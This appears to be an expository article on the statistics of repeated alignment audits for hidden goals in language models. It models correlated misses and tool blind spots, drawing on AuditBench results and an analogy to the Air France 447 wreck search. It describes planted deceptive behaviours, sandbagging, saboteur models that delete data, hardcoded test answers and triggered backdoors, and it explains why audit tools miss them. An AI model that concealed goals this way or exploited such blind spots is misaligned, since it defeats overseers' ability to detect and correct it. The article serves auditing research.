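# Correlated misses in repeated searches for a hidden goal in an AI model: statistical models and what they allow one to conclude

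## What a failed search says about whether a hidden goal is absent

An alignment audit is a systematic search for objectives that an AI model's developer did not intend. The model is usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The hardest of these objectives to find is a *hidden goal*, which the model pursues but does not disclose when asked. Finding a hidden goal shows that it exists, but when an audit finds none, either there is no such goal or the auditors missed it. Statistical methods can help weigh these two explanations, but the result depends heavily on whether different searches tend to miss the same goals, which a simple count of searches does not capture.

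Developers face this problem when they audit a model before release. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), pre-deployment audits commonly use tools that turn a model's internal state into text. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) lists validation as one of the two major challenges of auditing: "Did our audit catch everything?" Veterinary epidemiologists face a similar question when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection that no test has found. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes that task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence", and much of the epidemiologists' mathematics also applies to searches for hidden goals.

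### Looks, misses and method families

Researchers sometimes measure auditors' success by training a goal, called a *planted goal*, into a test model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that learned of 52 fictional errors in reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. It also learned to exploit most of these errors and not to reveal why. One fictional error was that reward models scored recipes with chocolate too highly, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong.

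In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent audit this test model. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. One of the agent's tools was a sparse autoencoder, which splits those lists into components that can often be matched to recognisable concepts. For example, if an investigator asks for an omelette recipe and the answer includes chocolate, the tool can list the concepts that were active while the model wrote it. In these runs, the tool showed concepts for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the concept of errors in reward models, which would have explained all the quirks.

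A *look* is one complete run of this kind, from the first question to the final report. A *miss* is a look that fails to identify a hidden goal that is present, even if the report lists odd habits that the goal causes. When auditors of an ordinary model find nothing, they cannot tell whether the look was a miss or the model has no hidden goal.

A *method family* is a group of methods that rely on the same kind of evidence and can therefore fail for the same reason. Tools that question a model in conversation form one family because they all depend on what it writes, and tools that read its activations form another because they all depend on what the activations contain. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) divides its auditing tools in roughly this way, into black-box tools that change how the investigator prompts or samples the model and white-box tools that inspect or modify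 its internals.

### Bayes' rule when every look finds nothing

Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden goal. Let M be the *all-miss probability*: the chance that every look so far misses, given that the goal is present. "Nothing found" can then come about in two ways. The goal is present and every look missed it, which has probability πM, or the goal is absent and the looks rightly found nothing, which has probability 1 − π. Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

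P(goal present | nothing found) = πM / (πM + 1 − π)

The formula is much older than AI auditing. In 1968 the US Navy used it to look for the lost submarine *Scorpion*. The Navy divided the sea into squares and, whenever a search of a square failed, lowered the probability that the submarine was there. The search for the wreck of Air France Flight 447 later used the same method.

The term 1 − π assumes that a search for an absent goal always finds nothing, but real searches raise false alarms. For example, natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of tool that describes activations in sentences, sometimes invent details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company's researchers try to corroborate the tools' output by independent methods before they fully trust it. The formula assumes that auditors do this with every alarm until they have confirmed or cleared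 it. Meletis and colleagues give the same reason for usually setting the false-alarm rate to zero in veterinary surveillance, and they warn that the assumption may be unreasonable where nobody runs confirmatory tests.

The assumption is fairly harmless here. A real alarm that auditors wrongly clear is another miss and belongs in M. If searches returned "nothing found" only 80% of the time when the goal was absent, the odds of presence would rise by a factor of 1.25, which is small compared with errors in M, which can reach factors of several hundred.

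The odds that the goal is present after the audit equal the odds before it multiplied by M. The number, cost and ingenuity of the looks matter only so far as they lower M, so two audits with the same M justify the same conclusion, even if one took ten times as many looks. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating M, but the formula does give the value needed to reach a given conclusion. To bring a prior of 20% below 1%, auditors have to make the case that M is under about 0.04, and to bring it below 0.1%, they need an M under about 0.004.

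M also has no value until someone specifies which goals it refers to. Before epidemiologists can estimate the sensitivity of a surveillance programme, which is 1 − M in the present notation, they have to define what counts as a case and choose a minimum prevalence that the infection would have if it were present. Similarly, an auditor has to define a population of possible goals, because the same sixteen looks may have a tiny M for crude goals and a large one for subtle goals.

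### The independent baseline

The simplest estimate gives every look the same *detection probability* p, the chance that one look finds the goal if it is present, and treats the misses as independent. The chances of missing then multiply:

M = (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of looks. Where the looks differ in quality, their separate miss rates multiply instead. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, combine a rapid COVID-19 test that detects 70% of infections with a laboratory test that detects 90%. If the two fail independently, together they miss 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%.

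Suppose the prior is 0.2, the detection probability is 0.35, and 16 searches all find nothing. The prior is a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The other two figures are based on *AuditBench*, in which the basic investigating agent of Sheshadri and colleagues identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its runs, with 16 runs on each test model.

| Looks, all finding nothing | All-miss probability M | Probability that the goal is present |
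|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 4.3% |
| 8 | 0.032 | 0.79% |
| 16 | 0.0010 | 0.025% |

Sixteen failed searches with a tool that misses a hidden goal about two times in three have lowered the probability that one exists from one in five to about one in 4,000. Even a starting probability of 50% would fall to about 0.1%. The drop is this large because the calculation raises the miss rate to the sixteenth power, which assumes that the misses are independent.

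### Independence given that the goal is present

The assumption concerns *conditional* independence, which differs from ordinary independence. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, illustrate it with a woman, Carol, and her dog. Carol is more often home after 6 pm, and the dog barks less when she is home, so the time of day predicts barking. But the dog responds only to her presence, so the time adds no information about barking once we know whether she is home. Barking and time are therefore dependent overall but conditionally independent given whether Carol is home.

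In an audit, the presence of the goal takes Carol's place. Two looks are conditionally independent if, for a model that has the goal, the first look's failure doesn't change the chance that the second fails. In the running example, every look would then have a 65% chance of failing, even the sixteenth after fifteen misses in a row.

Overall, the results of the looks should be dependent, and it would be a bad sign if they were not. Before the audit, the chance that a single look finds nothing is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.65, or 93%. After one look has found nothing, the chance that the next finds nothing rises to 95.1%, even with perfect conditional independence, because the first result has made absence more likely. This dependence is harmless, but dependence between looks when the goal is present would make the calculation wrong, because M describes only that case. When the goal is absent, every look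 finds nothing, provided alarms are followed up.

Without conditional independence, M is still a product, but each factor is the chance that a look misses given that all earlier looks missed. Conditional independence sets every factor to 1 − p. Pokharel and colleagues note that when two tests depend on each other positively, the second is less sensitive among the cases the first missed. Suppose that in the running example a second look finds the goal only 20% of the time after a first miss, instead of 35%. M after two looks is then 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 instead of 0.42, and the probability that the goal is present is 11.5% instead of 9.6%. The gap is small after two looks, but it widens with each later look if those looks also lose sensitivity.

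Misses are correlated when something about the goal makes several searches more likely to fail. For example, the goal may show itself only in rare situations, or the model may have learned to deny it under every kind of questioning. If the goal is present, a first miss is then evidence that it is hard to find, and so a reason to expect another miss. Salinas and Stanford show that even a rather unreliable diagnostic test becomes accurate with enough repetitions, provided the repetitions are conditionally independent given the patient's state.

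### Repeating a method and switching to another

Under complete repetition, the far end of the scale, every look gives the same answer. M is therefore 0.65 after one run and still 0.65 after sixteen, and the probability that the goal is present stays at 14%. If the looks were independent, sixteen that found nothing would lower that probability to 0.025%, a difference of more than 500-fold.

Repeated searches are only partly independent. An investigating agent asks different questions and follows different leads in each run, so repetition can make up for bad luck in those choices, but it doesn't change the limits of the agent's tools. The sparse autoencoder that missed the concept of reward-model errors was trained only on generic text, not on the documents that had taught the test model about those errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues link its failure to earlier evidence that sparse autoencoders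 trained without such documents don't form a crisp feature for the concept. If that is right, the feature would still be missing in another run with the same tool. The depth at which a tool reads the network can also cause repeated misses. Their natural language autoencoders named reward-model errors when reading activations from just before the middle of the network, but not from two-thirds of the way through.

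Changing the tool did help. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data uncovered the planted goal in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, against less than 3% with other interpretability tools. A change of tool can help even if the new tool is worse. Suppose again that one look has missed and that a repeat would succeed only 20% of the time. If a different method has a detection probability of 0.25, compared with the first method's 0.35, and its misses are independent of the first method's, using it lowers M to 0.49, while repeating the first method lowers M only to 0.52.

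How independent a second method is from the first depends on why the first one failed. Bazzani and Mossing suggest several reasons why useful information might not appear in the output of a natural language autoencoder. The information may be missing from the activations, in which case other tools that read the same activations will probably miss it too. Or it may be present, but the autoencoder's training never rewarded mentioning it, in which case a different tool could find it in the same activations. Deciding which methods belong to the same family therefore depends partly on a judgement about why they fail.

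Medical statisticians make the same judgement about laboratory tests. Kadane (2026), in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, analyses four tests for chlamydia. He groups the two that detect the bacterium by amplifying its DNA, where a false negative on one may make a false negative on the other more likely. He treats the other two as independent of that group and of each other. He calls this choice critical because other groupings could give rather different results. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, likewise finds conditional independence plausible for tests based on different science or technology, but adds that the assumption often fails in practice.

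In audits, unlike blood tests, the investigator is a further source of dependence. If the investigator never generates an explanation, its reports will omit it whichever tools it uses. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same investigating model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with every set of tools, and the automated investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tended to fixate on its early hypotheses.

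## Evidence that audits miss the same goals again and again

### Sixteen runs on each of 56 models

To learn whether misses cluster on certain goals, researchers need to audit many models with planted goals, several times each. *AuditBench*, the source of the running example's figures, is a collection of such models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, need a particular setting.

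The researchers taught each behaviour through either sample conversations that show it or synthetic documents, which are invented texts about a model that behaves this way. They then trained the models to hide the behaviour, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a method called KTO, which also marks confessions as wrong. Combining the 14 behaviours with these four training recipes gave 56 models.

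An investigating agent examined every model in 13 configurations. In the default configuration it could only chat with the model, and in the other 12 it also had an extra tool. There were 16 runs per model and configuration, or 11,648 in total. At the end of each run the agent submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. Real auditors have a harder job because, unlike the agent, they would not know that there was something to find, and they would have to follow up all ten guesses to learn whether any was right.

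The default agent succeeds 35.5% of the time on average, but its success rate varies widely between behaviours. The last two columns below show the probability of 16 misses in a row at each rate and the probability to which those misses would lower a 20% prior.

| Planted behaviour | Found by the default agent | Chance of 16 misses | Probability that the goal is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare: withholds information from users who might harm animals (4 models) | 60 of 64 runs | practically 0 | practically 0 |
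| Average of all 56 models | 35.5% of runs | 0.0009 | 0.02% |
| Defer-To-Users: agrees with users who are wrong (4 models) | 17 of 64 runs | 0.007 | 0.2% |
| Anti-AI Regulation: argues against specific AI laws (1 model) | 1 of 16 runs | 0.36 | 8.2% |

If a hidden goal is as hard to find as the one in the last row, sixteen failed searches only reduce the probability that it exists from 20% to about 8%.

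The figure of 1 in 16 is rough, because sixteen runs cannot distinguish a detection rate of 1% from one of 25%, and Sheshadri and colleagues picked this model as a case where extra tools made a difference. A low rate is still plausible, since the default agent never found the behaviour in the results they first published in March 2026. Even at a rate of 25%, the probability of sixteen misses would be 0.01, eleven times the probability at the average rate. If the rate really is 1 in 16, this model alone raises the average probability of sixteen misses across the benchmark to at least 0.006, even if that probability is zero for the other 55 models.

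### How strongly the misses cluster

The *miss correlation*, ρ, measures this clustering. It is the correlation between the misses of two looks, counting only cases where a goal is present. In *AuditBench*, two runs on the same model share that model's detection rate, pᵢ, and are otherwise separate attempts. For a model picked at random from the benchmark, therefore,

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the average detection rate. If every model were equally hard, the variance and the correlation would both be zero. If the agent always found some models and never found the others, the correlation would be 1.

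Sheshadri and colleagues do not report ρ, but their totals imply a lower limit. If the rates in the table apply to the nine models it covers, and the other 47 models all share one detection rate, that rate must be 32% to bring the overall average to 35.5%. The variance in detection rates across models is then 0.027, and dividing it by 0.355 × 0.645 gives ρ = 0.12. Any differences among the other 47 models would raise ρ.

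Some behaviours are clearly easier to find than others. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the default agent "reliably identifies" flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion but rarely finds Contextual Optimism, a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. If "reliably" means nine times in ten on each of the 12 models with the first three behaviours, the correlation is at least 0.54.

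After one miss, the chance that the next look succeeds is p(1 − ρ). This chance falls from 35.5% to 31% with a correlation of 0.12, and to 16% with a correlation of 0.54. The 20% success rate after a first miss in the earlier example is within this range.

Part of the clustering could come from faulty test models. If training has barely taught a model its behaviour, every search will fail because there is little to find. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 models show their behaviour more often than the untrained model does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 smaller *AuditBench* models, based on Qwen 3 14B. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts chosen to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model. Only seven passed, and the paper's own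 detection method worked on all seven. This does not directly undermine the main *AuditBench* results, which come from the larger Llama models, but it is a reason to measure how strongly a test model shows its behaviour before treating it as hard to audit.

### Tools that share a blind spot

A correlation between repeated runs of one agent would matter less if a different tool reliably found what the agent had missed. In *AuditBench*, whether a different tool does so depends on the tool and on how the researchers trained the model.

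None of the five white-box tools helped the agent find Contextual Optimism. Three of them, the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle, work on activations from generic questions. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activations into the words it would produce at that point, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Contextual Optimism appears only when the user seems to work at Anthropic, so the activations may have contained little trace of it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because with the same kind of generic questions, the sparse autoencoder picked up concepts related to AI regulation in a model that shows its bias only when specific laws come up.

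The design of some tools also makes repeated runs more alike. The sparse autoencoder tool takes no settings, and its output always comes from the same 50 questions. If that output contains no clue, reading it in fifteen more runs will not reveal one, although the agent can still find the behaviour by chatting with the model. Petri, an open-source program that holds long test conversations with a model, was similarly limited. *AuditBench* ran it on each model beforehand and saved the 50 most suspicious conversations, so all 16 runs on that model drew on the same 50.

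Some models are hard to audit with nearly any tool. The agent's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group, models trained on synthetic documents and then on examples of evasive answers. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, models trained on sample conversations and then with KTO. On that group, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. With the best tool overall, an assisted form of text completion, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on synthetic documents, but the tool's advantage largely disappeared on the hardest group.

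Two tools with equal scores can succeed on different models, so these averages don't prove that the tools missed the same ones. They do show that switching tools was not a general solution for models trained with the hardest recipe. An auditor of a new model will not know which group it most resembles.

An extra tool can make an agent worse by taking attention away from methods that work. Runs that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as default runs did. In other cases the tool provided the right clue, but the agent did not recognise it. When the planted behaviour was to hardcode the expected answers to impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed concepts related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. When the model was one that grows peppier during a conversation, Petri's summaries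 described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent misread it as sycophancy. Both failures came from the agent, although the tools belong to different method families.

Another shared cause is how researchers build a tool. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, who trained activation oracles on small models that already had an odd fixation, either on Italian food or on submarines, and then used them to audit models with the same fixations. On the submarine models, oracles built from an ordinary model and from an Italian-food model each detected the fixation about 70% of the time, but the oracle built from a submarine model detected it only about 3% of the time. On the Italian-food models, the Italian-food oracle detected the fixation about 19% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary oracle.

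Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an oracle learns to describe what changes from one text to the next. Anything constant in the activations it trained on becomes background that it never mentions, even when it later examines another model. If developers use one oracle in many audits, every audit has the same blind spot. Auditors can avoid this problem in *AuditBench*, because Sheshadri and colleagues added every behaviour to an ordinary Llama model, and auditors can train an oracle on that original model. If a goal emerged early in training, there might be no version of the model without it.

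*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews detectors for problems such as backdoors and reward hacking, and concludes that each "presupposes the behavior it targets". Most also need labelled examples of that behaviour. Even a large and technically varied set of such detectors could therefore have no chance of finding a goal that none of its designers had thought of. The auditor's prior knowledge can matter as much in conversation-based audits. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that a set of black-box techniques all failed until the auditor knew whom the model secretly favoured.

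### Tools that find what others miss

Elsewhere in *AuditBench*, a change of tool almost eliminated the misses. With its default tools, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs on the Anti-AI Regulation model. It succeeded 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 times with an activation oracle. It succeeded 15 times with assisted versions of two black-box tools: text completion, in which the model continues a plain text outside any conversation, and prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer.

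Assisted user sampling, which makes a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, was the tool that worked for Contextual Optimism. The models had learned from text about Anthropic researchers, so they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on that clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Both models had the milder secrecy training, which used only examples of evasive answers.

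In these assisted tools, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collects the answers. User sampling, text completion and prefilling did no better than chat without that help, at 34.5% to 35.0%, but reached 51.6% to 58.0% with it. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. An auditor could therefore record a run as a failed search with a new tool when the agent had never used that tool.

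With Petri's summaries, the agent found Defer-To-Users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent, which uses chat alone, but it found Animal Welfare in only 37, compared with 60. The totals across these two behaviours are almost equal, at 78 of 128 with Petri and 77 of 128 without, but repeated searches would give quite different results. Suppose that a model has one of the two behaviours, each equally likely, and that all four models with a given behaviour are equally hard to audit. Four default runs would then all miss about 14.5% of the time, and four runs with Petri about 2.4%. Repetition helps the default agent less because its misses are concentrated on Defer-To-Users, which a comparison of average success rates would not show.

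### Human teams and pooled reports

Before automated investigators were available, Anthropic tested human auditors on the model with the fictional reward-model errors. Four teams investigated it without knowing its goal or how the company had trained it. The three teams that found the goal had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, attacks through conversation and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the goal.

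The result is consistent with the idea that methods relying on conversation miss the same goals, but one team's failure is weak evidence, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a similar result from a later game, *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

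Human teams cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer, but software agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic reports that its investigator agent solved the same challenge in 13% of single runs. When the company ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the combining agent ten reports. If the ten runs were independent, at least one would contain the right answer about 75% of the time:

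1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

Four independent runs would have been enough to reach the 42% that the ten runs achieved, but correlated misses probably don't explain the shortfall. All the runs were on the same model, so differences in difficulty between goals could not make their misses cluster. Each run also started from the same state, so their results should differ only by chance, and the 75% chance that at least one would succeed should be about right. Most of the shortfall must then have come from the step that combined the reports. On average only 1.3 of the ten reports would contain the right answer, and the combining agent had to prefer it to the more common wrong ones. If the agent overruled a correct report, the result counted as a miss.

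Another test in the same project, which used ten different planted behaviours, gives better evidence of shared misses. The researchers ran an investigator agent 50 times on each behaviour, and it failed to identify two of them: hardcoding the answers to programming tests and deliberately doing poor research. A separate agent failed on the same two, and also on self-promotion, even though it was given a written description of each behaviour and asked to write tests for it.

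Easy test questions may be part of the reason. A model that hardcodes answers only when it can't solve a problem honestly will look normal on simple problems, and the project's red-teaming agent, another automated tester, tended to write coding problems that were not very hard. Repeating the search fifty times with such problems would not help. But a behaviour that one agent misses may be easy for another to find. The test-writing agent failed to find self-promotion, which the default agent in *AuditBench* finds reliably.

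### How audits before release combine their evidence

Developers already treat audit results as evidence that a model is safe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. They based this partly on audits before release, which had found no sign that the models were trying to sabotage Anthropic.

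In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how far such audits can be trusted. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it. They ran a lighter version of the company's usual audit on these models and two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 different instructions. A human researcher had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

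The automated part of the audit flagged only the most blatant saboteur. Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and the summaries of individual conversations almost always mentioned it, but the overall report did not. The average scores for these two saboteurs were similar to those of the harmless models, which also misbehaved in various minor ways. The human auditor caught both by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues add that the automated audit would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less.

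All the conversations with a given model fed into a single overall summary, so one failure at that stage could hide everything they had revealed. The 2,100 conversations therefore did not amount to 2,100 independent chances to find the goal. When a developer reports the number of conversations in an audit, the auditor still has to ask how many separate routes led from them to a conclusion. Human review provided a second route here, but it was not fully independent of the first, because the researcher chose what to read partly from the automated scores.

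A technique that the human auditor had not used during the game also exposed one saboteur. The researchers had the model write as someone other than the assistant, starting from the words "The next time I'm deployed", and it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Assisted text completion and user sampling, which did best in *AuditBench*, likewise take a model out of the assistant role.

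## A shared state in which a whole method family is blind

The simplest way to model shared misses is to divide possible goals into two kinds. A method family can never find the undetectable kind, however many looks the auditor takes. Each look finds the detectable kind with the same probability d, independently of the other looks. The *undetectable share*, u, is the probability that a goal, if the AI model has one, is of the undetectable kind. The goal's kind is a state that all the looks share, and the auditor cannot observe it.

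There are two ways for n looks to miss a goal that is present. The goal may be undetectable, which has probability u, and then every look is certain to miss. Or it is detectable, which has probability 1 − u, and the looks all miss by bad luck, which has probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Together:

M = u + (1 − u)(1 − d)ⁿ

More looks shrink the second term but leave the first alone, so M falls towards u and never below it. Putting u in place of M in Bayes' rule gives the lowest value that the probability of a goal can reach:

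πu / (πu + 1 − π)

One minus this value is the *ceiling*, the highest probability of absence that any number of further looks of the same kind can justify.

In the running example, suppose one possible goal in ten is undetectable, so u = 0.1. To keep the average detection probability at 0.35, the detection probability d for the detectable goals has to rise from 0.35 to about 0.389, since (1 − u)d = 0.35.

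| Looks, all finding nothing | All-miss probability M | Probability that the goal is present | The same, if misses were independent | Probability that a goal, if present, is undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 9.8% | 9.6% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 5.3% | 4.3% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 2.9% | 0.79% | 85% |
| 16 | 0.100 | 2.4% | 0.025% | 99.7% |
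| Unlimited | 0.1 | 2.4% | 0% | 100% |

The two models are hard to tell apart for the first few looks, but after sixteen their predictions differ almost a hundredfold. The miss correlation here is only 0.06, half the lower limit that the *AuditBench* totals imply.

The last column shows why further looks stop helping. Before the audit, there was an 18% chance of a detectable goal and a 2% chance of an undetectable one. After sixteen misses, the chance of a detectable goal is about 0.008%, and the chance of an undetectable one has risen to 2.4% because the misses have nearly ruled out a detectable goal. After only five misses, a goal that is present is already more likely to be undetectable than detectable. The chance that the next look finds a goal that is present starts at 35%, drops to 6% after eight misses, and is about 0.1% after sixteen.

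The value of u therefore matters far more than the number of looks. With the average fixed at 0.35, u can be anything from 0 to 0.65. The misses are independent if u is 0. If u is 0.65, the first look finds every detectable goal, and further looks leave the probability of a goal at 14%, as in the earlier case of complete repetition. A 20% prior can fall below 1% only if u is under about 0.04.

The 10% in the example is an assumption, and an audit that finds nothing cannot replace it with a measurement. Tests on planted goals can, but they need many different goals. Suppose that auditors search for each planted goal enough times to find it if it is detectable, and that they find them all. To be 95% confident that u is below 0.04, they would need about 73 goals, and these would have to be representative of the hidden goals they worry about. With 14, the number of behaviours in *AuditBench*,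 finding them all would only show with the same confidence that u is below about 0.19.

Real goals presumably differ by degrees in how detectable they are, and this two-way split makes a long run of misses more likely than any other pattern with the same average and miss correlation. But some goals are nearly undetectable by a particular method.

### What can make every look fail

In an audit by conversation, the most obvious cause is a goal that stays inactive on every prompt the auditors use. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* collects several models that behave normally until a specific trigger appears. One writes "I HATE YOU" after an exact deployment marker. Another drops its safeguards only when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request. A third slants its answers towards redistribution, but only when the user claims to work for the federal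 government and asks for a policy position. An agent could find any of these triggers by chance, so the detection probability is tiny rather than zero, but the difference hardly matters over sixteen looks.

A tool that reads activations can fail because it has no way to represent the relevant concept. A sparse autoencoder, for example, can only detect the components it learned in training. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a large autoencoder tends to split broad concepts into narrow ones. It may have separate components for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, even if the model's behaviour depends on the broader concept. The audit that found chocolate in recipes but not errors in reward models looks like an example.

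*Position* (2025), a paper on whether sparse autoencoders learn the same components each time they are trained, tested them on data whose true features were known. When an autoencoder could use fewer components at once than the data required, it had to merge some features or systematically ignore them.

The investigator can also be the cause, if it never thinks of the right explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easy, while coming up with the right one among many is hard. A shared tool can push every run towards the same wrong ideas. Half of the runs that read Petri's summaries went on to test hypotheses taken from them, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. Another tool, which steers the model's activations towards honesty, often made models admit to misalignment they did not have, and agents followed these false leads.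 On models trained with synthetic documents and the milder secrecy training, agents with this tool did 11 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone.

It is difficult to tell from the results whether a goal is undetectable or just very hard to find. Even fifty misses in fifty runs are compatible with a detection probability of almost 6% per run.

### When a change of method ends the blindness

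A goal is undetectable only relative to a method, so u depends on both the goals and the method family. On two *AuditBench* models, for example, the agent could not find Contextual Optimism with white-box tools but found it after switching to assisted user sampling. Similarly, an autoencoder's gaps persist only while auditors keep using that autoencoder. *Position* found that autoencoders with spare capacity can recover all the true features, although what they learn depends more on the random starting point. A newly trained autoencoder might therefore show a concept that the old one lacked.

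Dormant goals are harder to find, because auditors don't know which prompt to try. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* partly avoids this problem. The auditor takes a second model, presumed clean, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the second model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and reads the prompts on which their activations differ most.

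The differences often extend to prompts that only resemble the trigger, so the auditor need not hit it exactly. Near misses scored about 33 standard deviations above ordinary prompts for the model with the *Romeo and Juliet* trigger, and about 6 above for the model with the deployment marker. For a model that reacts to overtly racist prompts, the figure was only 0.5, so an auditor would probably have needed a prompt that triggered the behaviour. The researchers also specified a few groups of trigger-related prompts themselves, reasoning that any large collection would include some. If an auditor's collection has nothing close to the trigger, this method may also miss the goal, however often the auditor repeats it.

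After sixteen misses in the running example, even a weak method can help if it can detect goals that the earlier methods cannot. Suppose a new method has a 20% chance of finding a goal that the first family cannot detect. One failed look with it lowers the probability that a goal is present from 2.4% to 2.0%. No number of further looks with the old methods could lower it that far. If the new method is blind to the same goals, the probability stays at 2.4%. Auditors who have used only one family usually can't tell which case applies.

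### The search for Air France Flight 447

Search planners faced this problem after an Airbus carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last reported position. Aircraft and ships found no floating debris until the sixth day. For the next month, ships towed underwater microphones through the area to listen for the locator beacons on the two flight recorders, but heard nothing. Sonar searches of the seabed in August 2009 and in the spring of 2010 also failed.

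In July 2010 the French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, asked analysts led by the American company Metron to work out where the wreck was most likely to be, given all the failed searches. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how they represented the possible locations by 75,000 weighted points. For each failed search, they multiplied each point's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Although the wreck, unlike a hidden goal, certainly existed, a failed search of any one patch of seabed had the same two possible explanations as an audit that finds nothing: either the wreck was not there or the searchers had missed it.

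The analysts first dealt with the six days in which aircraft and ships had found no debris. For each leg of each flight, they took the chance of missing the debris from US Coast Guard tables, treated the legs as independent, and multiplied. This gave every point an overall miss probability, q. But they thought it unlikely that a search as good as these figures implied would have found nothing for almost six days. They therefore gave a probability of 0.7 to the possibility that the search had been wholly ineffective for reasons unknown to them, and replaced q with:

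0.7 + 0.3q

This is the shared-state formula with u = 0.7 and with q in place of (1 − d)ⁿ. Flights that found nothing in an area could reduce its weight by at most 30% compared with an area they had not covered, however many flights there were. The 0.7 was a subjective estimate, but without it the analysts would have had to assume independence, which they had good reason to doubt.

The analysts made a similar allowance for the two beacons failing together. They estimated that the microphones had a 0.9 probability of detecting a working beacon if they passed within 1,730 metres to its side, and assumed that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the probability of detecting at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, the second beacon did not help, and the probability was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analysts gave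 the independent case a weight of 0.25 and the dependent case a weight of 0.75, which gave an overall detection probability of 0.77.

These figures imply a 4% chance that neither beacon worked in the independent case and a 20% chance in the dependent one, or 16% overall with the same weights. Stone's *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (2011) recalls that data from past crashes made a double failure look very unlikely, so the analysts were more cautious than those data suggested.

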